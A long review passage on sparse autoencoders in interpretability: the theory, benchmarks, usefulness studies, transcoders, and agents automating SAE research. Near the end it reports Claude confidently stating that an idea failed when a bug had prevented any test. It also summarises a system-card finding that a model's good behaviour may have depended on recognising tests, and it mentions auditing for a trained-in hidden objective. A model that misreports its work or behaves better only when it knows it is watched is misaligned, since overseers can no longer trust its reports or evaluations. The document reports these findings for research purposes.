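Dorrell tested the condition by training dictionaries with two directions on data made from two known features. He varied the angle between the features and how often they occurred together. The dictionaries recovered the features reliably only when the condition held. Correlated features could still be recovered if some inputs covered the necessary range. He contrasts this with two recent proofs of recovery that make stronger assumptions about the data. Cui and colleagues (2026) assume extreme sparsity and no positive overlap between feature directions, while Tang and colleagues (2025) use an approximate loss that is valid only when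 features are sparse enough.

The theory also explains why researchers have found no natural dictionary size. As the dictionary grows, the best solution keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction has its own latent. Dorrell shows that, for N activations, the problem has no poor local optima once there are at least N(N + 1)/2 latents. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used in 2023, that is about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents. Real dictionaries are far smaller, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and different seeds can still lead to different solutions.

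Dorrell mostly explains what researchers had already seen. Splitting had been known since 2023, Chanin and colleagues had traced absorption to hierarchies in 2024, and Matryoshka autoencoders had reduced absorption before his paper appeared. OpenAI had also reported the frequently active latents with nearly opposite directions that he explains. His new contribution is a condition that researchers can check for any pair of latents without first knowing which features form a hierarchy.

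Dorrell tested his conditions on real autoencoders, which met them on their training data but violated them more as the test data became less similar to it. Some of the relationships between latents therefore depend on the training text as well as on the network, and the conditions can be used to detect when a dictionary no longer suits the text it is applied to.

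## Whether better autoencoders proved more useful, 2024 to 2026

The gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs all needed fewer active latents than the original autoencoder to reach the same fidelity. Researchers had optimised sparsity and fidelity largely because they could calculate both without knowing a model's features. In 2024 they began testing whether these gains made autoencoders more useful for tasks such as classifying text or changing what a model writes.

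### Models that play board games

For a board game, researchers can list what a model ought to represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models saw only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can recover the board state from their activations. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders on each model.

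They checked the latents against properties such as "there is a knight on f3". With 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, chess has 768 of these. One score, coverage, takes the single latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores:

coverage = average over properties g of maxᵢ F₁(latent i, g)

The other score, board reconstruction, combines latents. For each property, it selects every latent that fires with the property present at least 95% of the time, and predicts the property whenever any of those latents is active.

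Suppose a knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and two latents each fire on a different 50 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has perfect precision but fires on only half the cases, so its F1 score is 0.67. Together they cover every case, and the reconstruction is perfect.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
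| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The best autoencoders therefore captured most of the board, but seldom with one latent per piece and square. Reconstruction scores were near zero for random weights, so the latents depend on something the model learned. The probes did better still, though they were trained on the correct answers.

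Fidelity and sparsity only partly predicted these scores. Both scores were highest near the bend in the curve of fidelity against L0, where researchers already expected to find the best autoencoders. But dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on the board than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked equally good on the usual measures.

Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a new penalty, the sum of zᵢᵖ, with p falling from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, a latent of 0.1 adds 0.63 to the penalty and a latent of 1 adds 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active latents. Autoencoders trained this way matched gated ones on coverage and took less computation.

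### SAEBench

Language has no known set of features to test autoencoders against, as the board state provides in chess, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight partial tests in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven kinds on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000.

| Test | What it measures | Result on Gemma 2 2B |
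|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions | BatchTopK best at L0 below 100 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent fires | Rises with dictionary size |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent detects a known concept | Scores lie close together |
| Absorption | Whether general latents miss cases they should detect | Matryoshka best |
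| RAVEL | Whether edits can move Paris to Japan but leave its language French | Matryoshka best |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents removes, say, gender from a classifier of professions | Matryoshka best |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents spares other concepts | Matryoshka best |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else | ReLU about as good as newer designs |

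Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, also led on sparse probing at the usual levels of sparsity. They did best on five of the eight tests, but they were worse than TopK and BatchTopK at reconstructing activations with few latents, so anyone choosing an autoencoder by fidelity alone would have rejected them.

The newer designs were still an improvement overall. The original ReLU autoencoder had the lowest fidelity, and every other design beat it on absorption and on the three tests of separating concepts by editing or deletion. But the newer designs ranked differently from test to test. For example, gated autoencoders recovered more of the loss than those trained with the falling-p penalty, but had more absorption.

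Larger dictionaries had better fidelity and more interpretable latents, but in most designs they showed more absorption and were worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause, because a concept spread over many narrow latents is harder to delete. Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved at removing spurious correlations as they grew. No level of sparsity was best on every measure, and the researchers recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

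These results come mostly from one layer of one model. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents the relevant concepts poorly. Some tests are also noisy because they cover few concepts.

An average over latents can also hide problems with the ones that contribute most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's share of the total latent value on each input. In the median autoencoder, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total. The latents with the largest shares were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to have near-duplicates. Sparser autoencoders tended to depend more on such latents, so part of the effect of lowering L0 may be to concentrate activity in a few poor latents.

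### Classifying text

SAEBench mostly compares autoencoders with one another, but their usefulness also depends on how they compare with simpler methods. SAEBench acknowledges that simpler methods did better on several of its tasks.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for probing, which means training small classifiers on a model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most experiments used Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders.

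For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They expected latents to help most when data were scarce or unreliable, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn spurious patterns.

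The researchers asked what a practitioner would gain by having autoencoders available. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without them. If they had tried many autoencoders on each task and reported the best test result, some would have won by luck.

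With plenty of data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve meaningfully with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. When the researchers mislabeled some training examples, plain logistic regression did better than the autoencoder probe. Logistic regression also usually did better on eight tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for instance because it was in another language.

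Latents at first seemed useful for finding mistakes in the datasets and for detecting properties spread over several tokens, but simple methods achieved similar results once they were improved. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out other uses. Their study is strong evidence about probing because they tested many tasks and didn't let the autoencoders benefit from lucky choices.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, suggest that this is because an autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so the latents can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does, and they usually contain less. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out a benefit, because latents could still make the information easier to find from a few examples. The experiments with scarce data tested for this benefit and found none.

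### Steering

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

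3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of them gives zero.

Averaged over two sizes of Gemma 2 and two layers of each, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, compared with about 0.17 for steering with autoencoder latents. The simpler method of adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.24. Autoencoders also did poorly at detecting the concepts.

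Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the labels were much of the problem. AxBench used descriptions of each latent that a language model had written from the text that activates it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users had already tagged the posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how often each latent fired in each post, found the tag that each latent's firing rate best predicted, and kept the 50 best pairs of latents and tags.

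With these labels, steering on several forums scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional weight matrices. Steering with randomly chosen latents and their old labels reproduced the poor AxBench result. The new method also checked each latent's effect on the model's output, but omitting this check made little difference. Latents that matched a topic in the text therefore tended to produce that topic when activated.

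Jørgensen and Hansen's results are good evidence against the claim that latents can't steer, but weaker evidence against the claim that simple methods are better. AxBench starts from a list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found a good latent. They also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately. They took their LoRA score from AxBench, which used harder labels. Prompting remained ahead, and its score rose with the easier labels, so LoRA's might have risen too.

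Choosing better latents has also helped slightly on AxBench's own concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a filter that selects latents based on both the text that activates them and their effects on the output. The filter brought a 23% improvement in a combined measure of steering score and number of concepts kept, but the starting score was only 0.14 out of 2.

Sparse autoencoders look more useful when compared with editing neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that partly suppressing latents removed a concept more precisely than partly suppressing neurons. That supports the original reason for building autoencoders, but someone who only wants to change a model's output can usually do so with a prompt.

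### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results and said it would give autoencoder research a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including attempts to trick the model that differed from those in the training data. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder latent couldn't even fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training autoencoders on conversations narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

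This was only one task, but it was the kind of safety problem the team had hoped autoencoders would help with, and they had helped develop the gated and JumpReLU designs. They did not give up on the method entirely, and Gemma Scope 2 followed that December.

### Controls with random weights and directions

Other researchers asked whether autoencoders could score well without a trained model, or even without proper training of their own. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on trained and random Pythia models. They used several kinds of random model. One kept the trained token embeddings and replaced all the other weights with random numbers of a similar size, and another replaced the embeddings too. Autoencoders scored much worse on a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared than on any of the other models.

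The control suggests that latents can be easy to describe merely because the same word always enters the model as the same vector. Heap and colleagues point out that random layers can also preserve sparse structure. If the input is Dz, with z sparse, multiplying it by a matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with different directions. An autoencoder might therefore recover the structure of the text from an untrained model.

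The board-game models gave the opposite result, with almost no board reconstruction from random weights. The two findings are compatible. A list of moves doesn't show where the pieces are, so the model has to compute their positions. Many of the latents in random language models, however, respond to a single token in the text. A random model is therefore a useful control, but a test can distinguish it from a trained one only if it measures something the trained model had to compute.

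*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders, first on synthetic data. Each data point combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which were random directions in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

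This is a hard problem by the compressed-sensing rule, which requires roughly k log(m/k) dimensions, or about 100 here with a constant of 1. But TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure did not reveal the difference.

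On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One had fixed random dictionary directions, one had fixed random encoder directions, and the third could adjust its dictionary directions only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8. These are the scores they highlight:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
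|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If random directions score nearly as well, a high score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features. Fully trained latents could still be meaningful, because the scores may miss a real difference between them and random directions.

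The restricted autoencoders were also only partly random, because training still adjusted the encoders when the dictionary directions were fixed, and the dictionaries when the encoder directions were fixed. Keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 to a starting direction also leaves considerable freedom. A unit-length direction can have a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and 0.6 along any perpendicular one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a latent that started out unrelated to a feature could end up with a similarity of 0.6 to it.

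### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from probing, steering and unlearning, tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance and has many other ways to act on it. They consider autoencoders more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concepts matter and needs a list of candidates.

Their main example is work by Rajiv Movva and colleagues on what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on vectors that represent whole headlines and looked for latents that predict engagement. The descriptions of those latents, such as "economic inequality", become hypotheses for further study. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

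The distinction fits the evidence reasonably well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were known and support it with only two main examples. Discovery also needs fair comparisons, for instance with asking a language model to suggest hypotheses from the same headlines. (For the 2026 ICML conference, Peng and colleagues shortened the title, which had originally gone on to advise against using autoencoders to act on known concepts.)

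Sparse feature circuits, which Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, show how discovery can lead to a useful edit. Each circuit is a graph of the latents that contribute to one behaviour and their effects on each other. To find it, the researchers estimate how much the output would change if each latent were switched off, then keep the latents with the largest effects. They include the reconstruction error as a separate part of the graph, so the circuit doesn't leave out what the autoencoders missed.

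The best-known test in "Sparse Feature Circuits" used a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier relied heavily on gender and was right only about 62% of the time on balanced data. A person then read through the latents in its circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy rose to about 88%, and to 93% after retraining, which matched a classifier trained on balanced data.

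The correction required no examples of female professors or male nurses, which is an advantage over ordinary probing. However, the model was small and the bias was unusually clear. SAEBench adapted the method into its test of spurious correlations, but selected the latents automatically.

### What laboratories use

Anthropic's main tool for tracing computation has moved from autoencoders to transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

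z = ReLU(Ux + b)

MLP(x) ≈ Dz + c

The latents can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used a version in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later layer.

The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt, replaced its MLP layers with transcoder latents, and added the transcoders' errors back so that the output was unchanged. They also held the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt. One latent's influence on another is then linear. If a latent has a value of 2 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with a later latent's encoder direction, it adds 1 to the later latent's pre-activation. An attribution graph shows the most important influences, from the words of the prompt to the prediction.

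One graph suggested that the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed this latent in the original model, the line ended with a different word. Testing the original model matters because the graph describes the replacement model, which might work differently. The researchers said their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

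Laboratories also use autoencoders to look for problems they can't specify in advance. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams tried to identify a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and autoencoders were among their tools. Searching the training data also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that autoencoders were necessary. The same year, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's latents before and after training on bad advice and found a latent for a "toxic persona" that controlled much of the resulting misbehaviour.

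The system card Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) describes a similar audit. Researchers found that latents for fake or suspicious content had become more active during the later stages of training. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested sometimes made it behave worse, so its good behaviour in tests may have depended partly on recognising the tests. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (February 2026), researchers used both autoencoder latents and attribution graphs to investigate unexpected behaviour.

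## How much the path owed to theory and how much to trial

Some researchers hope to repeat the success of sparse autoencoders with other theories, so it matters how much theory contributed to that success. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give theory most of the credit. They want to build interpretability tools from renormalisation, a framework in physics for describing a system at different scales, and present the sparse autoencoder as an example to follow.

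### From hypothesis to tool

According to Greenspan and colleagues, researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, then studied it in toy models with known features. They borrowed compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics to study real models. Greenspan and colleagues estimate that sparse autoencoders entered mainstream interpretability research less than a year after the toy-model paper.

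| Work | Date | Months after the toy models |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models of superposition | September 2022 | 0 |
| Interim report by Sharkey and colleagues | December 2022 | 3 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | 12 |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | 13 |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 20 |

The first tests of sparse autoencoders came less than a year after "Toy Models of Superposition". The two papers that made the method widely known came out about a year after it and still tested whether the method worked. Adoption seems to have taken one to two years, which is still quick.

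The case study's starting point matters more. Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2017, Olah and colleagues proposed superposition in 2020, and Yun and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary to BERT in 2021. The case study leaves out the 2017 and 2021 work, which makes the step from theory to tool look shorter than it was.

This history also follows only the strategy that succeeded. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested three ways to deal with superposition, and Anthropic explored all of them. One was to train models without superposition, which Anthropic gave up. That strategy came from the theory just as much as the successful one did, so any estimate based on this history of how often theory leads to a useful tool should count it too.

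Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that "feature" has no consistent definition, that different training runs can give different dictionaries, and that latents are not guaranteed to reflect how the model computes its output. So even in their account, the theory led to a usable tool but did not establish that the tool finds what the theory describes.

### The case for trial and error

Nobody seems to have published a full history arguing that the path owed more to trial than to theory, but parts of the argument are easy to find. It holds that the method existed before the toy models, that it succeeded in 2023 because of more data and a better training recipe, and that researchers chose the 2024 designs by measuring trade-offs. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse on a Stanford University website, alludes to the first point in the line "SPINE set the rules way back, but now it's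 cool", which refers to the 2017 autoencoder for word vectors.

Bricken and colleagues place their work in a longer tradition of applying dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders to neural networks, including SPINE and the work on BERT. They had been exploring the autoencoder as one of several approaches, and they credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on it. They had significant problems with overfitting when they used standard dictionary-learning methods.

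The author contributions section of "Towards Monosemanticity" says it is hard to convey how much work Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton put into adjusting the algorithms and settings. Without a good measure of success, the team felt it was "wandering in the dark" to some extent. Once the method worked on a small model, the team expected much of the remaining work to be a difficult engineering and scaling problem.

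The 2024 designs used some theory. A formula explained shrinkage, and a proof justified the gradient that trains JumpReLU thresholds. But these results concern sparse coding and optimisation, and would hold whether or not language models use superposition. The superposition hypothesis had little influence on the choice between a gate, a threshold and TopK.

### What the theory added

The best argument for theory's role is that it specified what researchers should look for. Superposition implies an overcomplete set of sparsely active directions, and Bricken and colleagues point out that finding such a set is exactly the problem of dictionary learning. Templeton and colleagues call dictionary learning "the natural approach" for anyone who accepts superposition and linear features.

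Looking for more features than a network has dimensions was not the obvious approach. Research on disentanglement, which tries to separate the factors that explain a set of data, typically looks for only as many factors as the space has dimensions. If a network stores three features in two dimensions, no such method can give each feature its own axis. A researcher who only rotated the axes might wrongly conclude that the activations contained no interpretable features.

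The reply is strong, but it doesn't show that the theory was necessary. The dictionaries for word vectors were already overcomplete, and Yun and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with only an analogy to word vectors to guide them. The theory's influence on later work is easier to document. Sharkey and colleagues were responding to the toy models, and according to Bricken and colleagues, the toy-model paper's case for dictionary learning also motivated Cunningham and colleagues. Yun and colleagues' BERT paper seems to have prompted no comparable burst of work.

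Toy models were also useful for experiments, and Bricken and colleagues write that having cases with known features was crucial to their early progress. For example, they found by trial how much the autoencoder's biases mattered, using toy models that came from the theory.

Some later decisions had both practical and theoretical reasons. Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. On the theoretical side, they expected this to reduce the problem of features spread across layers. They chose the middle of the model because earlier studies suggested they would find abstract features there.

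### Why new designs came so quickly

The gated, TopK and JumpReLU papers appeared within four months of each other in 2024. Researchers could move this fast because a computer can calculate fidelity and L0 without anyone reading the latents. Open models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma let different groups test their designs on the same networks. Experiments could also be small. Bricken and colleagues had chosen a one-layer model partly because training dictionaries on it took little compute, which let them try many settings.

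Having a single number to lower also made larger runs easier to plan. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy for quality after finding that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, as long as the L1 coefficient was reasonable. They had little confidence that the loss was the best measure, but it let them choose the learning rates for their larger runs by extending trends from smaller ones.

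These targets did not measure absorption, agreement between random seeds or usefulness on practical tasks, all of which are much more expensive to measure on a language model. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), by an independent researcher, estimates that properly evaluating one design change with SAEBench can easily cost over $1,000 in computing, because the scores are noisy and each test needs several seeds and sparsity levels. The cheaper targets therefore had an advantage even after researchers knew their weaknesses.

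### Automating the search

Jacob Pfau (2025), in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, argues that an AI system might do interpretability research if progress is a number that a computer can check. He assumes AI systems that match research scientists at leading laboratories on well-defined, month-long tasks.

In his proposal, one AI agent invents an interpretability method and applies it to a model once, much as a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder. Another agent then uses the result on tasks the inventor has not seen. One task might be to predict which training examples would most improve the model. The reward depends on how much the method improves the second agent's answers and how much computation it saves, compared with working without it. Finding the correct answers may take a lot of resources, but researchers only have to do it once to score any number of methods.

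This reward is closer to what researchers want than fidelity is. A dictionary that reconstructs activations perfectly would get no reward if it didn't help with the tasks. Pfau thinks that about 25 tasks would be enough. He excludes any task that a language model has to judge, because the search would learn to exploit the judge's biases. This seems to rule out automated interpretability scores as a target. He gives a 15% chance that methods that only optimise the model's behaviour would beat interpretability on every reward of this kind.

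Pfau expects automation between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence, but says it may need progress in theory. For example, the reward has to balance accuracy against computation, and finding the right balance by trial and error could take too many resources. He also says that conceptual problems, such as defining what it means for an AI system to seek power, have no known metric that could be specified in advance.

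The superposition hypothesis is an intermediate case. In 2020, no score would have rewarded proposing it. A reward like Pfau's could in principle credit such an idea, but only after someone had turned it into a method that made better predictions.

### Agents that redesign autoencoders

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given a benchmark with about 16,000 known features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. The best existing design, a Matryoshka autoencoder, detected these features with an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear probes trained on the correct answers. Training an autoencoder took about 20 minutes on one graphics card. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result.

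Overnight, the F1 score rose to 0.95. After another day, with occasional suggestions from the researcher, it reached 0.97. The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced these gains:

| Change | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Start with more active latents and reduce the number during training | An option in the researcher's code, which Claude tried unprompted |
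| Block some of the gradients between nested dictionaries | An option in the code, which the researcher suggested |
| Add a correction step to the encoder | Claude, adapting a 2010 paper |
| Give slightly more weight to badly reconstructed inputs | Claude, adapting a paper on rare concepts |
| Sort latents by how often they fire before nesting them | The researcher |

Several of these ideas were old. Makhzani and Frey had lowered the number of active latents during training in 2013. The correction step came from the work of Gregor and LeCun, whose trained encoder imitated a few steps of iterative thresholding. Claude's version first encodes the activation as usual:

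p = U(x − c) + b, z = BatchTopK(p)

It then measures what the reconstruction got wrong, adjusts the pre-activations and selects again:

p′ = p + 0.3 U(x − c − Dz), z′ = BatchTopK(p′)

For example, suppose the directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) are used for both encoding and decoding, with zero biases. The activation x = 2d₁ + 0.7d₂ has pre-activations 2, 0.7 and 1.2. Keeping the two largest wrongly selects d₁ and d₃, which leaves an error of (−0.72, 0.7, −0.96). The correction changes the pre-activations to 1.78, 0.91 and 0.84, so the encoder now correctly selects d₁ and d₂, although their values should be 2 and 0.7.

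With more than three correction steps, or with a learned value in place of 0.3, the autoencoder explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. On a language model, where nobody knows the true features, the higher explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

It is unclear whether any of these gains carry over to language models. The correction step seemed to break language-model autoencoders at a strength of 0.3, and at lower strengths its effect was hard to distinguish from noise. The researcher suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one synthetic model. A commenter on the essay warned that agents try so many ideas that some will raise the score by chance. Another commenter had used Claude agents to reach an F1 score of 0.989 with a different change, which switches off latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. This commenter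 hadn't tested the change with SAEBench either.

Claude also needed supervision. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It also tended to keep building on its first successes until the researcher pushed it to try something different.

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system for automating computational research in general. They warn that short-sighted searches can reduce agents to little more than "flexible hyperparameter optimization engines". When their system drafts a task, it checks that the search and the final evaluation use different data, which makes it harder to mistake a lucky score for progress.

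Agents have also worked with finished autoencoders. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best latent for each of 20 concepts in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 131,072 latents. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for latents chosen by experts. Agents came close to the experts at finding latents that fire on the right text, with a top score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at finding latents that steer the model's output, with a top score of 31.5 against 57.8. Like Claude in the design experiment, they often misread their own measurements.
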